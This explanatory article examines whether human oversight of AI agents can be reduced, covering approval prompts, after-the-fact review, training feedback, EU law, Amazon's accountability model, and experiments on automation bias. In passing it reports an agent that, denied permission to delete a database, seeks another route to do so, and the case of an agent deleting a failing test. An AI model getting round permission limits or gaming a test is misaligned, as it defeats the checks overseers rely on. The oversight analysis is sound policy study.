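# Can human oversight of AI be dropped as too messy without making AI less aligned with human values?

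## What is a human in the loop, and what would dropping one mean?

A human in the loop is a person whose approval or judgement an automated system needs before its output takes effect. For example, a radiologist may have to confirm a computer's reading of a scan before it enters the patient's file, or a programmer may have to press "approve" before an AI system can change a file. Pressure to remove this person has grown as AI systems have begun to carry out long tasks by themselves. Companies and engineers who want to do so usually argue that people are slow, inattentive or inconsistent. Their opponents reply that removing human judgement would make an AI system less aligned with human values.

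Alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts on the values of the people it serves and affects, including where its instructions are incomplete or wrong. The last part of that definition matters most. A coding agent, for example, is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out by writing files and running commands on a computer. If a developer tells it to make a failing test pass, it can fix the fault in the program or delete the test, and either would satisfy the instruction. An aligned agent fixes the fault, even though nobody told it to keep the test. The definition also includes people who gave no instructions, such as customers whose records are in the database the agent is working on.

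### In, on and over the loop

Many coding agents ask before they run a command. Suppose a developer wants to free up space on a server, and the agent finds a large folder of old files and prepares a command to delete it. With a human in the loop, the agent shows the developer the command and waits for approval before running it. With a human on the loop, the agent deletes the folder and keeps working while the developer watches a running log and can halt it. With a human over the loop, the developer decides beforehand which folders the agent may touch, sees neither the command nor the log, and checks at the end of the week whether the server runs well and whether anything is missing.

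The main difference between being in the loop and being on it is what happens when the person does nothing. If an AI tries to delete something while the developer is at lunch, the work waits if the developer is in the loop, but the deletion goes through if the developer is on it.

Scholars use the term more loosely than this. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats such people, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. Their definition includes people whom others would describe as on the loop, and it does not require the person to be good at the job. They chose it because laws often put someone into a process without making sure that the person can do anything useful there. Other scholars count only people who have some meaningful influence on the outcome. Someone who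 formally decides but lacks the time, information or power to change the result meets the first definition but not the second, and this arrangement is called nominal oversight.

Where the loop begins and ends is also a matter of choice. Crootof and her co-authors use the example of an elevator, which lost its human operator long ago and is fully automatic if its task is to move up and down on request. But if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. Similarly, a developer who has switched off all of the coding agent's approval prompts is out of the loop for running commands but still in the loop for building the product, since the agent does nothing until the developer asks. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it has a human in the loop.

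### Four things that can be dropped

"Dropping the human" can refer to at least four changes, and a company can make any one of them without the rest.

The most discussed change is ending human approval of single actions. The coding agent either runs its commands without asking or submits them to an AI reviewer, a model that approves, blocks or grades another model's actions or outputs in place of a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that real-time supervision can be the most important kind of oversight because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. A later check can't restore a folder the agent has deleted if there is no backup.

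A company can also stop reviewing results afterwards. Today a developer may review an agent's changes before they reach customers, or an auditor may check a month of logs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish this "systemic" oversight from real-time oversight. Systemic overseers look at many outputs together, often over days or weeks, and respond by retraining or redesigning the system. They can find problems that approving actions one at a time would miss, such as a slow decline in accuracy or unequal treatment of two groups. Each deletion an agent makes might look harmless, but a month of them may remove records that the company must keep.

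Human feedback in training is different again, because it comes before the agent meets any particular command. People judge a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model on those judgements. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece about the EU rules, describes hundreds of contractors OpenAI relies on to read real users' prompts and grade the answers. Developers can replace such people with AI feedback, where another model judges the outputs. The replacement can also happen without the developer deciding on it. McClune cites a September report by the news site 404 Media that several of those contractors had lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading.

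This third change, dropping human feedback from training, affects alignment differently from dropping approvals. An approval prompt filters a model's actions without changing the model, so a company that removes it lets more of the agent's existing mistakes through. Training feedback shapes what the model tends to do in every later task and for every later user, so an agent trained without human feedback may learn to make different mistakes, or fewer.

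That leaves the authority of humans to set a system's aims and to stop it. Somebody decides what the coding agent is for and which machines it may access, and somebody can switch it off. Crootof and colleagues stress that people keep much of this authority even in systems that look fully automatic: they choose the design, select the training data, pose the question that the system answers and act on the result. A company that lets an AI reviewer approve its agent's commands formally keeps all of this authority, but in practice the authority depends on the other checks. Gaube and her co-authors point out that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. An owner who has dropped both approvals and after-the-fact reviews still has an off switch, but has much less information for deciding when to use it.

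Whether dropping the human makes AI less aligned depends on which of these four we mean. An experiment on how often people approve bad commands provides evidence about approvals but very little about training. Similarly, a case in which an agency stopped auditing its results provides no evidence against an AI reviewer whose work people still audit. The following sections therefore treat the four separately.

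### What the person is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles for a human in the loop. Most people who argue about dropping the human assume the job is to catch errors, but that belongs to only one of the nine, which the paper calls corrective. The corrective role includes spotting plain mistakes, countering bias that the system absorbed from its data, and adapting a sound general recommendation to an unusual case. In their example of an unusual case, a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions.

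Other roles concern the people a decision affects. A human can give them reasons for the decision, which they may accept or contest. Some writers, particularly in Europe, hold that letting a machine decide an important matter treats a person as an object, so a human decision-maker protects dignity whether or not the decision improves. A human can also bear responsibility for the outcome, fairly if he or she had the power to change it, or unfairly if blamed for a system he or she could not control. Human involvement also slows things down, which is sometimes the purpose. For example, requiring a human to approve each trade would make high-frequency trading much slower.

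The remaining four roles are more varied. People take over when the automation breaks down, and they help users deal with a system that is hard to use. They may be in the loop to keep their jobs, a motive that the three authors say is often presented as error correction. Or they are there so that a regulator can show that something has been done, and the authors suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this purpose.

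The roles require different powers. A developer who is there to correct a coding agent must understand the agent's commands and be able to refuse them. A person who has to justify a decision needs insight into how the system reached it, but need not be able to change it. Someone who is there to take the blame needs only to be present. Evidence about one role therefore doesn't settle the others. If an AI reviewer caught more bad commands than the developer did, that would be a strong reason to drop the developer as a corrector, but it wouldn't settle who answers to a customer whose files are lost.

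### What the law requires now

The best-known duties to involve a human are in European law, and they are narrower than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article, as printed in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then safeguards must be in place, and these may include a right to obtain human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The United Kingdom, which inherited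 the article, has since replaced it with four new ones, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

The weak point is the word "solely". Crootof and colleagues cite an objection by the legal scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale that Article 22 covers only the last step of a decision. If software ranks a thousand applicants and a manager then picks one of the top five, a human has made the final decision, and the ranking that ruled out the other 995 may fall outside the article (though not the rest of the GDPR). How much the human must do is also disputable. Kaminski has argued elsewhere that the involvement must be meaningful to count. The EDPS advises, as a practical matter and not a legal reading, that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it ran by itself.

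Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes into more detail. It covers only "high-risk" systems, which include certain biometric, hiring and student-assessment tools as well as AI in some regulated products. Under the current text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

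- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its silence, without checking other available evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

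That list doesn't require a person to approve each output. A human on the loop, who watches and can step in, could satisfy it. The article requires approval only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It exempts policing, migration, border control and asylum from this rule if the double check is considered disproportionate under the law.

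These duties do not yet apply. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and student assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 would normally apply to the coding agent on the developer's server, because tidying up files is not on the high-risk list and the agent is not making a decision about a person. These two provisions would therefore not normally prevent the company from dropping its approval prompts.

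McClune complains that nobody says who the human in the loop is or how to enforce the requirement. The first half of this complaint is slightly overstated. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation still decides who these people are and how much time they get.

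### Is "loop" too vague to assure anything?

Some researchers would rather abandon the phrase "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that it now serves to make AI decision systems sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes products sound clean. Part of their case is that the phrase lets companies promise control while only providing information. In the remote-controlled machines of early automation research, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the moving parts, and a person could sit in that loop and steer. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. The researchers accept that training on human feedback is a genuine loop, but add that nobody designed it to provide oversight.

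Their claim that today's decision systems contain no control loop fits a credit-scoring program better than a coding agent. The agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next command, and an approval prompt is part of that loop. Their complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar view from the technical side. It argues that arrangements called "human in the loop" fail in different ways, that the failures are often outside the human's control, and that UK and EU law focuses on certain arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want. It also warns that the human can become a scapegoat.

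Wilson and colleagues want to replace the label "human in the loop" with a description of who is involved and at what point, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any measured effect. Two companies could both advertise that their coding agents have a human in the loop. At the first, a developer sees a dozen risky commands a day, each with an explanation, and turns some of them down. The developer at the second clicks through several hundred a day and has not refused one in months. Removing the developer would take away a working check at the first company, but very little protection against bad commands at the second.

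## Why do critics call human oversight too messy?

Critics usually picture the human overseer as a developer who clicks through several hundred commands a day and refuses none. They complain that such people are slow compared with the systems they check, and that hiring enough of them to keep up is expensive. They also say that overseers are inconsistent, approving a command one day and rejecting it the next, and that their attention fades when the task repeats. These complaints don't assume that AI has better judgement than people, since even a reviewer with excellent judgement would need time to read and would get bored.

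Slowness, cost and inattention are mainly objections to having people approve individual actions. Inconsistency is also an objection to other kinds of oversight, because people who audit a month of logs or grade a model's answers for training disagree with one another too.

### How many actions can one person check?

Suppose a coding agent takes an action every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. If the agent has to wait for each approval, every action takes 42 seconds and the agent completes about 86 an hour instead of 300. Hiring more reviewers doesn't speed this agent up, since it usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

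The company could instead let the agent run and have people read its actions afterwards. With one reviewer, unread actions would pile up at 180 an hour, leaving 1,440 after an eight-hour day, which would take another twelve hours to read. Keeping up would take two and a half reviewers per agent, so a company with ten agents would need 25. At $50 an hour each, they would cost $1,250 for every hour the agents run.

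Security software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, and an analyst then finds out whether it is an attack. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), reports in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that an AI agent has processed over five million alerts this year, taking about 60 seconds for a task that takes a person half an hour. Processing five million alerts by hand would occupy 1,250 people for a year of 2,000 working hours. A month earlier in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a colleague, Godfrey (2026), had put the agent's time at five minutes and the potential saving at $2.7 million a year. Neither gives the share of real attacks that the agent wrongly dismissed, so it is hard to know what the saving is worth.

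Human review can take so long that the delay itself causes harm. Godfrey reports that the time one group of attackers takes to hand a break-in over to another fell from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds last year, so a reviewer who needs 30 seconds would already be late. In a more extreme example, Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had never heard anyone argue against using AI to intercept incoming missiles.

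So nobody can sensibly approve every action of a fast agent. But most of a coding agent's actions, such as reading a file, are harmless. If only one in twenty needs approval, the reviewer sees 15 an hour and spends seven and a half minutes on them in total. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, recommends something like this, with people keeping the final decision on "high-consequence" operations, such as changing valuable production data, moving money or sending sensitive information outside the company. The hard part is then picking out the right actions in advance.

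### Why attention fades

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, complained to The Register in June 2026 that people's attention slips when they have to approve an agent's actions over and over. He said they start well, then do an acceptable job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Two later articles, The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* and Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026), repeat his complaint.

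Brandwine's explanation is normalisation of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut gradually becomes the normal way to work. His example is an emergency room full of beeping machines. On the first day a nurse jumps at every alarm, but the patient is always fine. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse stops responding and eventually misses a real one.

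The same thing can happen with approval prompts. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the reviewer sees 120 an hour, a harmful one turns up about once in a working day. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time. The reviewer may not learn about the exception, because, as Hembree points out, the consequences of a bad approval often arrive much later. Approving actions unread can therefore seem safe for a long time even if it isn't.

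This is an argument from analogy, and the experiments on how well people catch a machine's mistakes are a more direct test. The analogy also supports a milder conclusion than dropping human oversight, since a hospital whose nurses ignore alarms can keep the nurses and remove most of the false alarms. AWS similarly argues that people approve by reflex when every action an agent takes needs approval, so companies should stop asking them about routine, low-risk actions. It adds that this reflexive approval shifts liability to people "who have been placed in a position to fail".

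### What Amazon would put in its place

Brandwine calls his alternative "accountability end to end". Nobody has to approve each step, but a named person remains responsible for everything an agent does. If Brandwine's agent writes a script that causes an outage, he is responsible. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the activity log distinguishes what an agent did on an employee's behalf from what the employee did. According to The Next Web, the aim is to make employees think about how they deploy agents without making them afraid to use them.

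Accountability doesn't stop a bad command, so Amazon adds automatic limits. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and a further policy narrows these to what the current task requires. Brandwine also describes an agent that has to upgrade a database and decides to delete and rebuild it. Telling the agent that it lacks permission to delete the database helps little, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. Explaining that the deletion would interrupt a live service, and that it must not cause an interruption, has worked much better. AWS nonetheless advises against relying on instructions for security, since an attacker may be able to override them. It wants the firm limits set outside the model, so that they apply even if the model reasons against them or loses track of them.

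In the terms used earlier, Brandwine would drop most approvals but keep after-the-fact records and human authority over what agents are for. This is a serious alternative, but it has a weakness that AWS identified in the arrangement it criticises. The person who deployed the agent answers for actions they never saw. That is fair if the person could set the agent's permissions sensibly and understand what those permissions allowed. If not, the blame has only moved from the reviewer to the deployer. Brandwine also acknowledges that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail and agents don't, so all deterrence has to work through the human. Much therefore depends on the automatic limits, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* concludes from an incident at Amazon that agents without robust guardrails bring a new kind of risk.

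AWS is also more cautious than the headlines about Brandwine suggest. It wants agents to earn autonomy one type of operation at a time. A company records what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what happened next. If the recommendations hold up over a long period, the company moves from prior approval to later review and eventually to full autonomy for that operation. It restores closer oversight if the results get worse. The comparison depends on human approvals, so a company that skipped them from the start would have less evidence that it could do without them.

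### Do Google, Microsoft and IBM agree?

The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon. Google's own statements support this, at least for security work, but Microsoft's and IBM's do not.

Godfrey writes that the industry needs to move from a human in the loop to a human "over the loop". TechRadar's *'An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans'* quotes deSouza's April description of a future "agentic fleet" that does much of the routine security work while humans oversee it. But Google Cloud describes its current focus as semi-autonomous, with analysts still in the loop and full autonomy as an eventual goal.

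Microsoft's supposed agreement rests on *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, an essay by its chief executive (Nadella, 2026). Nadella wants companies to build AI systems that learn from their own staff and records, so that they don't hand their expertise to a few model makers. He expects human knowledge and judgement to become more valuable as this happens, and writes that without human direction "you have compute running in circles". The Next Web appears to have added the contrast with human checkpoints itself.

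IBM leans toward keeping human oversight. *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, which IBM published, calls for human oversight and accountability over decisions throughout an AI system's life. Rob Thomas, an IBM executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that "nothing is completely hands off" and that people review the fixes IBM's software writes before anyone deploys them. But IBM shares Brandwine's worry about responsibility without control. In a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, IBM (2026) found that two-thirds were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and it recommends designing control into the systems.

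All of these companies have something to sell. Amazon sells an AI recruiter that interviews job applicants with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, and its customers can run many more agents if nobody has to approve what the agents do. Hembree raises this commercial interest and rightly adds that it doesn't make Brandwine wrong. IBM has the opposite interest, because it sells software for managing agents' permissions. Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, asks which humans authorised an agent's transaction and gave consent while it ran, on a page that promotes this software. These commercial motives are a good reason to look for evidence from people who sell neither agents nor controls, and there is plenty of such evidence on inconsistency.

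### How much do people disagree?

Brandwine says that humans "are not terribly consistent". The most thorough version of this complaint is *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. A bathroom scale is noisy if it gives a different reading each time you step on it. Bias is the average error, such as two kilos if the scale always reads two kilos too high.

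For judgements that take the form of a number, the two combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left side of the equation is the average squared error. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how widely they scatter around their own average. Bias and noise enter the equation in the same way, so reducing noise by a given amount lowers the average squared error as much as reducing an equally large bias by the same amount.

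Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, estimate how many hours it would take to restore a folder if the agent deleted it. The true answer is 10. Each makes an estimate twice, some weeks apart. Ana says 8 and then 10, and Ben says 14 and then 16. Their errors are −2, 0, 4 and 6, so the mean squared error is (4 + 0 + 16 + 36) / 4 = 14. It breaks down as follows:

| Part of the error | How it arises | Contribution |
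|---|---|---|
| Bias | The average estimate is 12, which is 2 too high | 2² = 4 |
| Noise between judges | Ana averages 9 and Ben 15, each 3 away from 12 | 3² = 9 |
| Noise within one judge | Each estimate is 1 away from that person's own average | 1² = 1 |
| Total | | 14 |

Most of the error here comes from which of them happened to be on duty. A rule that always answered 12 would reduce the mean squared error from 14 to 4, although it uses no information that Ana and Ben lack. A rule that always answered 14 would be just as consistent, but its mean squared error would be 16, which is worse than theirs.

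Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of variation in judges' decisions. Level noise is the variation that arises because some judges are stricter than others overall. Pattern noise comes from differences in what each judge is strict about, as when one is strict with building firms but lenient with restaurants. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, and it can come from tiredness, mood or the previous case.

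They measured noise at an insurance company. Its executives wrote realistic descriptions of clients. Underwriters, the employees who set premiums, then priced the same clients independently, without knowing that the exercise was about disagreement. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Executives expected a difference of about 10%. The median was 55%, as when one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and the other $16,700.

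These errors don't cancel out. If the right premium lies between the two quotes, the company may lose the customer with the high one and loses money on claims with the low one. One senior executive put the annual cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody had noticed the problem, because each client normally sees only one underwriter. Companies can miss inconsistent approvals of an agent's commands in the same way, because they rarely show one command to two reviewers and compare the answers.

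Noise alone isn't a reason to remove people, however. If four people judge a case independently and the company averages their answers, noise falls by half. But adding reviewers also makes human judgement slower and more expensive, which worsens the critics' other complaint, about cost. A fixed rule is attractive because it removes the noise at almost no cost.

### Do formulas predict better than experts?

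In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting outcomes such as success in training or a patient's response to treatment. The experts weighed the available information in their heads, while the formulas used fixed weights. In nearly all the studies, the formulas did as well as the experts or better.

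William Grove and colleagues (2000) updated the comparison in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16%, depending on the method of counting. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experience didn't eliminate the experts' disadvantage, which was larger when the information included an interview.

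Critics call human oversight messy partly because human judgment is noisy, meaning that people weigh the same kind of evidence differently from one case to the next. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. For each psychologist, he built a formula that imitated how that person weighed the test scores. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The formulas used no information that the psychologists lacked, but they applied the same weights every time.

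This is strong evidence for using rules to combine information, but somewhat weaker evidence for dropping people altogether, because humans chose what went into the formulas and, in many of the studies, also made the observations. An AI reviewer also differs from Meehl's formulas. A formula with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same case, while AWS describes the models behind AI agents as "probabilistic". An AI reviewer built on such a model may give different answers to the same case, and its errors could be large even if its answers were consistent.

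Meehl himself allowed an exception for facts that are too rare to be included in a formula, but that anyone can verify and whose effect is hardly in doubt. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula. Similarly, a coding agent might follow a rule that lets it empty the temporary folder on a day when a colleague has left the only copy of the payroll there. A person who knows this should stop the deletion, because applying the rule consistently doesn't make up for missing that fact.

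The exception is narrow, and Meehl worried that experts would claim it too often. An expert who overrides the formula whenever a case feels unusual brings back the noise that the formula removed. Whether overrides help depends on how often people are right about the exceptions. Some of the best evidence on that comes from judges and managers who overrule algorithms.

### When is disagreement an error?

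The noise equation measures error against a right answer. If we didn't know that the right answer was 10 hours, we could still see that Ana and Ben disagree, but we couldn't say that always answering 12 would be an improvement. The insurance study measured disagreement without correct premiums to compare against. That disagreement was evidence of error because everyone involved accepted that a client should get the same price whenever the facts are the same.

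The assumption holds well where events eventually settle the matter, such as whether a patient responds to treatment or a loan is repaid. It also holds for many questions about a coding agent's actions, such as whether a folder it deleted contained the only copy of the payroll. If two reviewers disagree about that, at least one is wrong, and a more consistent reviewer with no greater bias would be an improvement.

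Criminal sentencing is a harder case because no later event reveals the correct number of years. Yet most people think it unfair for a sentence to depend on which judge was available, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count this variation as noise too. But the argument for reducing it is that defendants should be treated equally, and a uniformly harsh rule could do that without being just.

They count variation as noise only when it is "unwanted", since nobody wants every film critic to write the same review. Many judgments about AI are more like the film review than the payroll folder. Two people may disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving, or whether an agent should delete customers' old messages to save on storage. If they know the same facts and differ only in what they care about, their disagreement is evidence about human values, and averaging it away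 or replacing it with a rule would discard that evidence.

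## How well do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Brandwine's claim that people soon do a poor job of approving an agent's actions rests on an analogy with hospital alarms. Psychologists have tested the problem more directly since the 1990s, first in flight simulators and later with doctors. They typically give people an automated aid, make it fail on purpose in some cases, and measure the share of failures people catch, called the catch rate. In several of these experiments, the catch rate was about half or lower, even when people knew the aid could fail.

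A reviewer who catches only half of an AI system's mistakes may still be better than no reviewer, as long as they don't change too many of its correct answers to wrong ones. A low catch rate alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to keep the reviewer.

### Flight simulators and automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring. They call it an error of omission when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. A developer would make this error by overlooking a dangerous command because the coding agent hadn't marked it as risky. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. A developer would make this error by letting the agent delete a folder it called unused,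 even though the file list on the screen showed customers' records in it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

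Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, as their average numbers of correct responses show:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
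| 6 that the aid didn't announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which its instruction was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Users of the aid gave about eleven more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. Since it was right far more often, each failure hurt about four times as much as each success helped. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events.

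The comparison with the aid acting alone matters more to anyone who wants to drop the human. The aid would have got 88 of 100 events right if it had carried out its own instructions. Having a student check it raised the score only to 88.67, because the students corrected between five and six of its twelve failures but failed to respond correctly to about five events that it had announced properly.

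These were students who were busy with a joystick, but professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

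Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. So when a company asks its reviewers whether they checked a command before approving it, their answers may be sincere but wrong.

Amazon's plan to make a named person answer for everything an agent does may not be enough to make that person check. In the same experiment, the researchers told some pilots that they would be held accountable, and this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

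Adding a second person didn't help either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The partner sat at the same screen and also had arithmetic problems to do, so the study didn't test the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification.

### When do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

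On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better than people, adding them made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

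| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI made 27 mistakes on a hundred hotel reviews. People corrected some of them, but the joint score was 69, so they must have spoiled four more answers than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They didn't test this, but it fits the numbers.

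A reviewer therefore has to let good actions through as well as catch mistakes. The share of good actions that a reviewer wrongly stops is called the false-stop rate. It matters more as the AI improves, because there are more good actions to stop wrongly and fewer bad ones to catch. A reviewer who works the same way in both cases can improve a mediocre AI's results but worsen an excellent one's.

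The kind of task mattered too. Combining people with AI reduced performance when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). It seemed to help when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Approving or rejecting a command is a task of the first kind. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, which suggests that a company can't fix its approval prompts just by adding explanations to them.

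The averages may not apply directly to coding agents. Results varied enormously between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance between the person and the AI. They showed a gain of about the same size as the creative tasks (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be chance. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against asking someone to second-guess an AI that is better than they are at the same judgement, but it is much less informative about a developer who knows something the agent doesn't, such as where a colleague has left the payroll.

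### What happens when a reliable AI starts to fail?

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Experience clearly helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of those mammograms.

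In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a system that breaks down during use. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

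The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI would have done alone in the first block, but better from the second block onward. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the physicians caught 58% of its mistakes there, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make people harder to mislead by having them think about the case first. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to do better, but overall it did no better than the group that saw the AI's answer first. In the last block it did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65%. With 24 people in each group, a gap of little more than one recording in ten is weak evidence that judging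 first does harm, but it is better evidence that judging first doesn't reliably keep people from being misled.

The group that judged first also shows what its members would have said without the AI. The accuracy of their first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, even when the pictures no longer matched the sounds, so these physicians often had the right answer and gave it up. Their confidence in their first answers did fall, though. They seem to have taken each disagreement as a sign that they, and not the AI, were getting worse.

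Deferring to the AI was reasonable at first. Suppose a physician who reads 80% of recordings correctly works with an AI that really is right on 96%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 recordings, the AI will be right and the physician wrong about 19 times, and the reverse will happen about 3 times. The AI is therefore right in 86% of their disagreements, so the physician should usually defer. But they should disagree on only about two recordings in ten, and in the last block such a physician would have disagreed with the AI on eight in ten.

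After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. The whole decline took place over 40 recordings, which gave them little time to notice it, and they had none of the other patient information a clinic would provide. But a clinic would add fatigue, interruptions and time pressure, and a real fault might be subtler than an AI that is always wrong.

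Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor with one patient, because they can track an AI's results across many patients. This supports the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. It also suggests that a company that relies on approval prompts to reveal a failing agent is leaving detection to the person with the least data.

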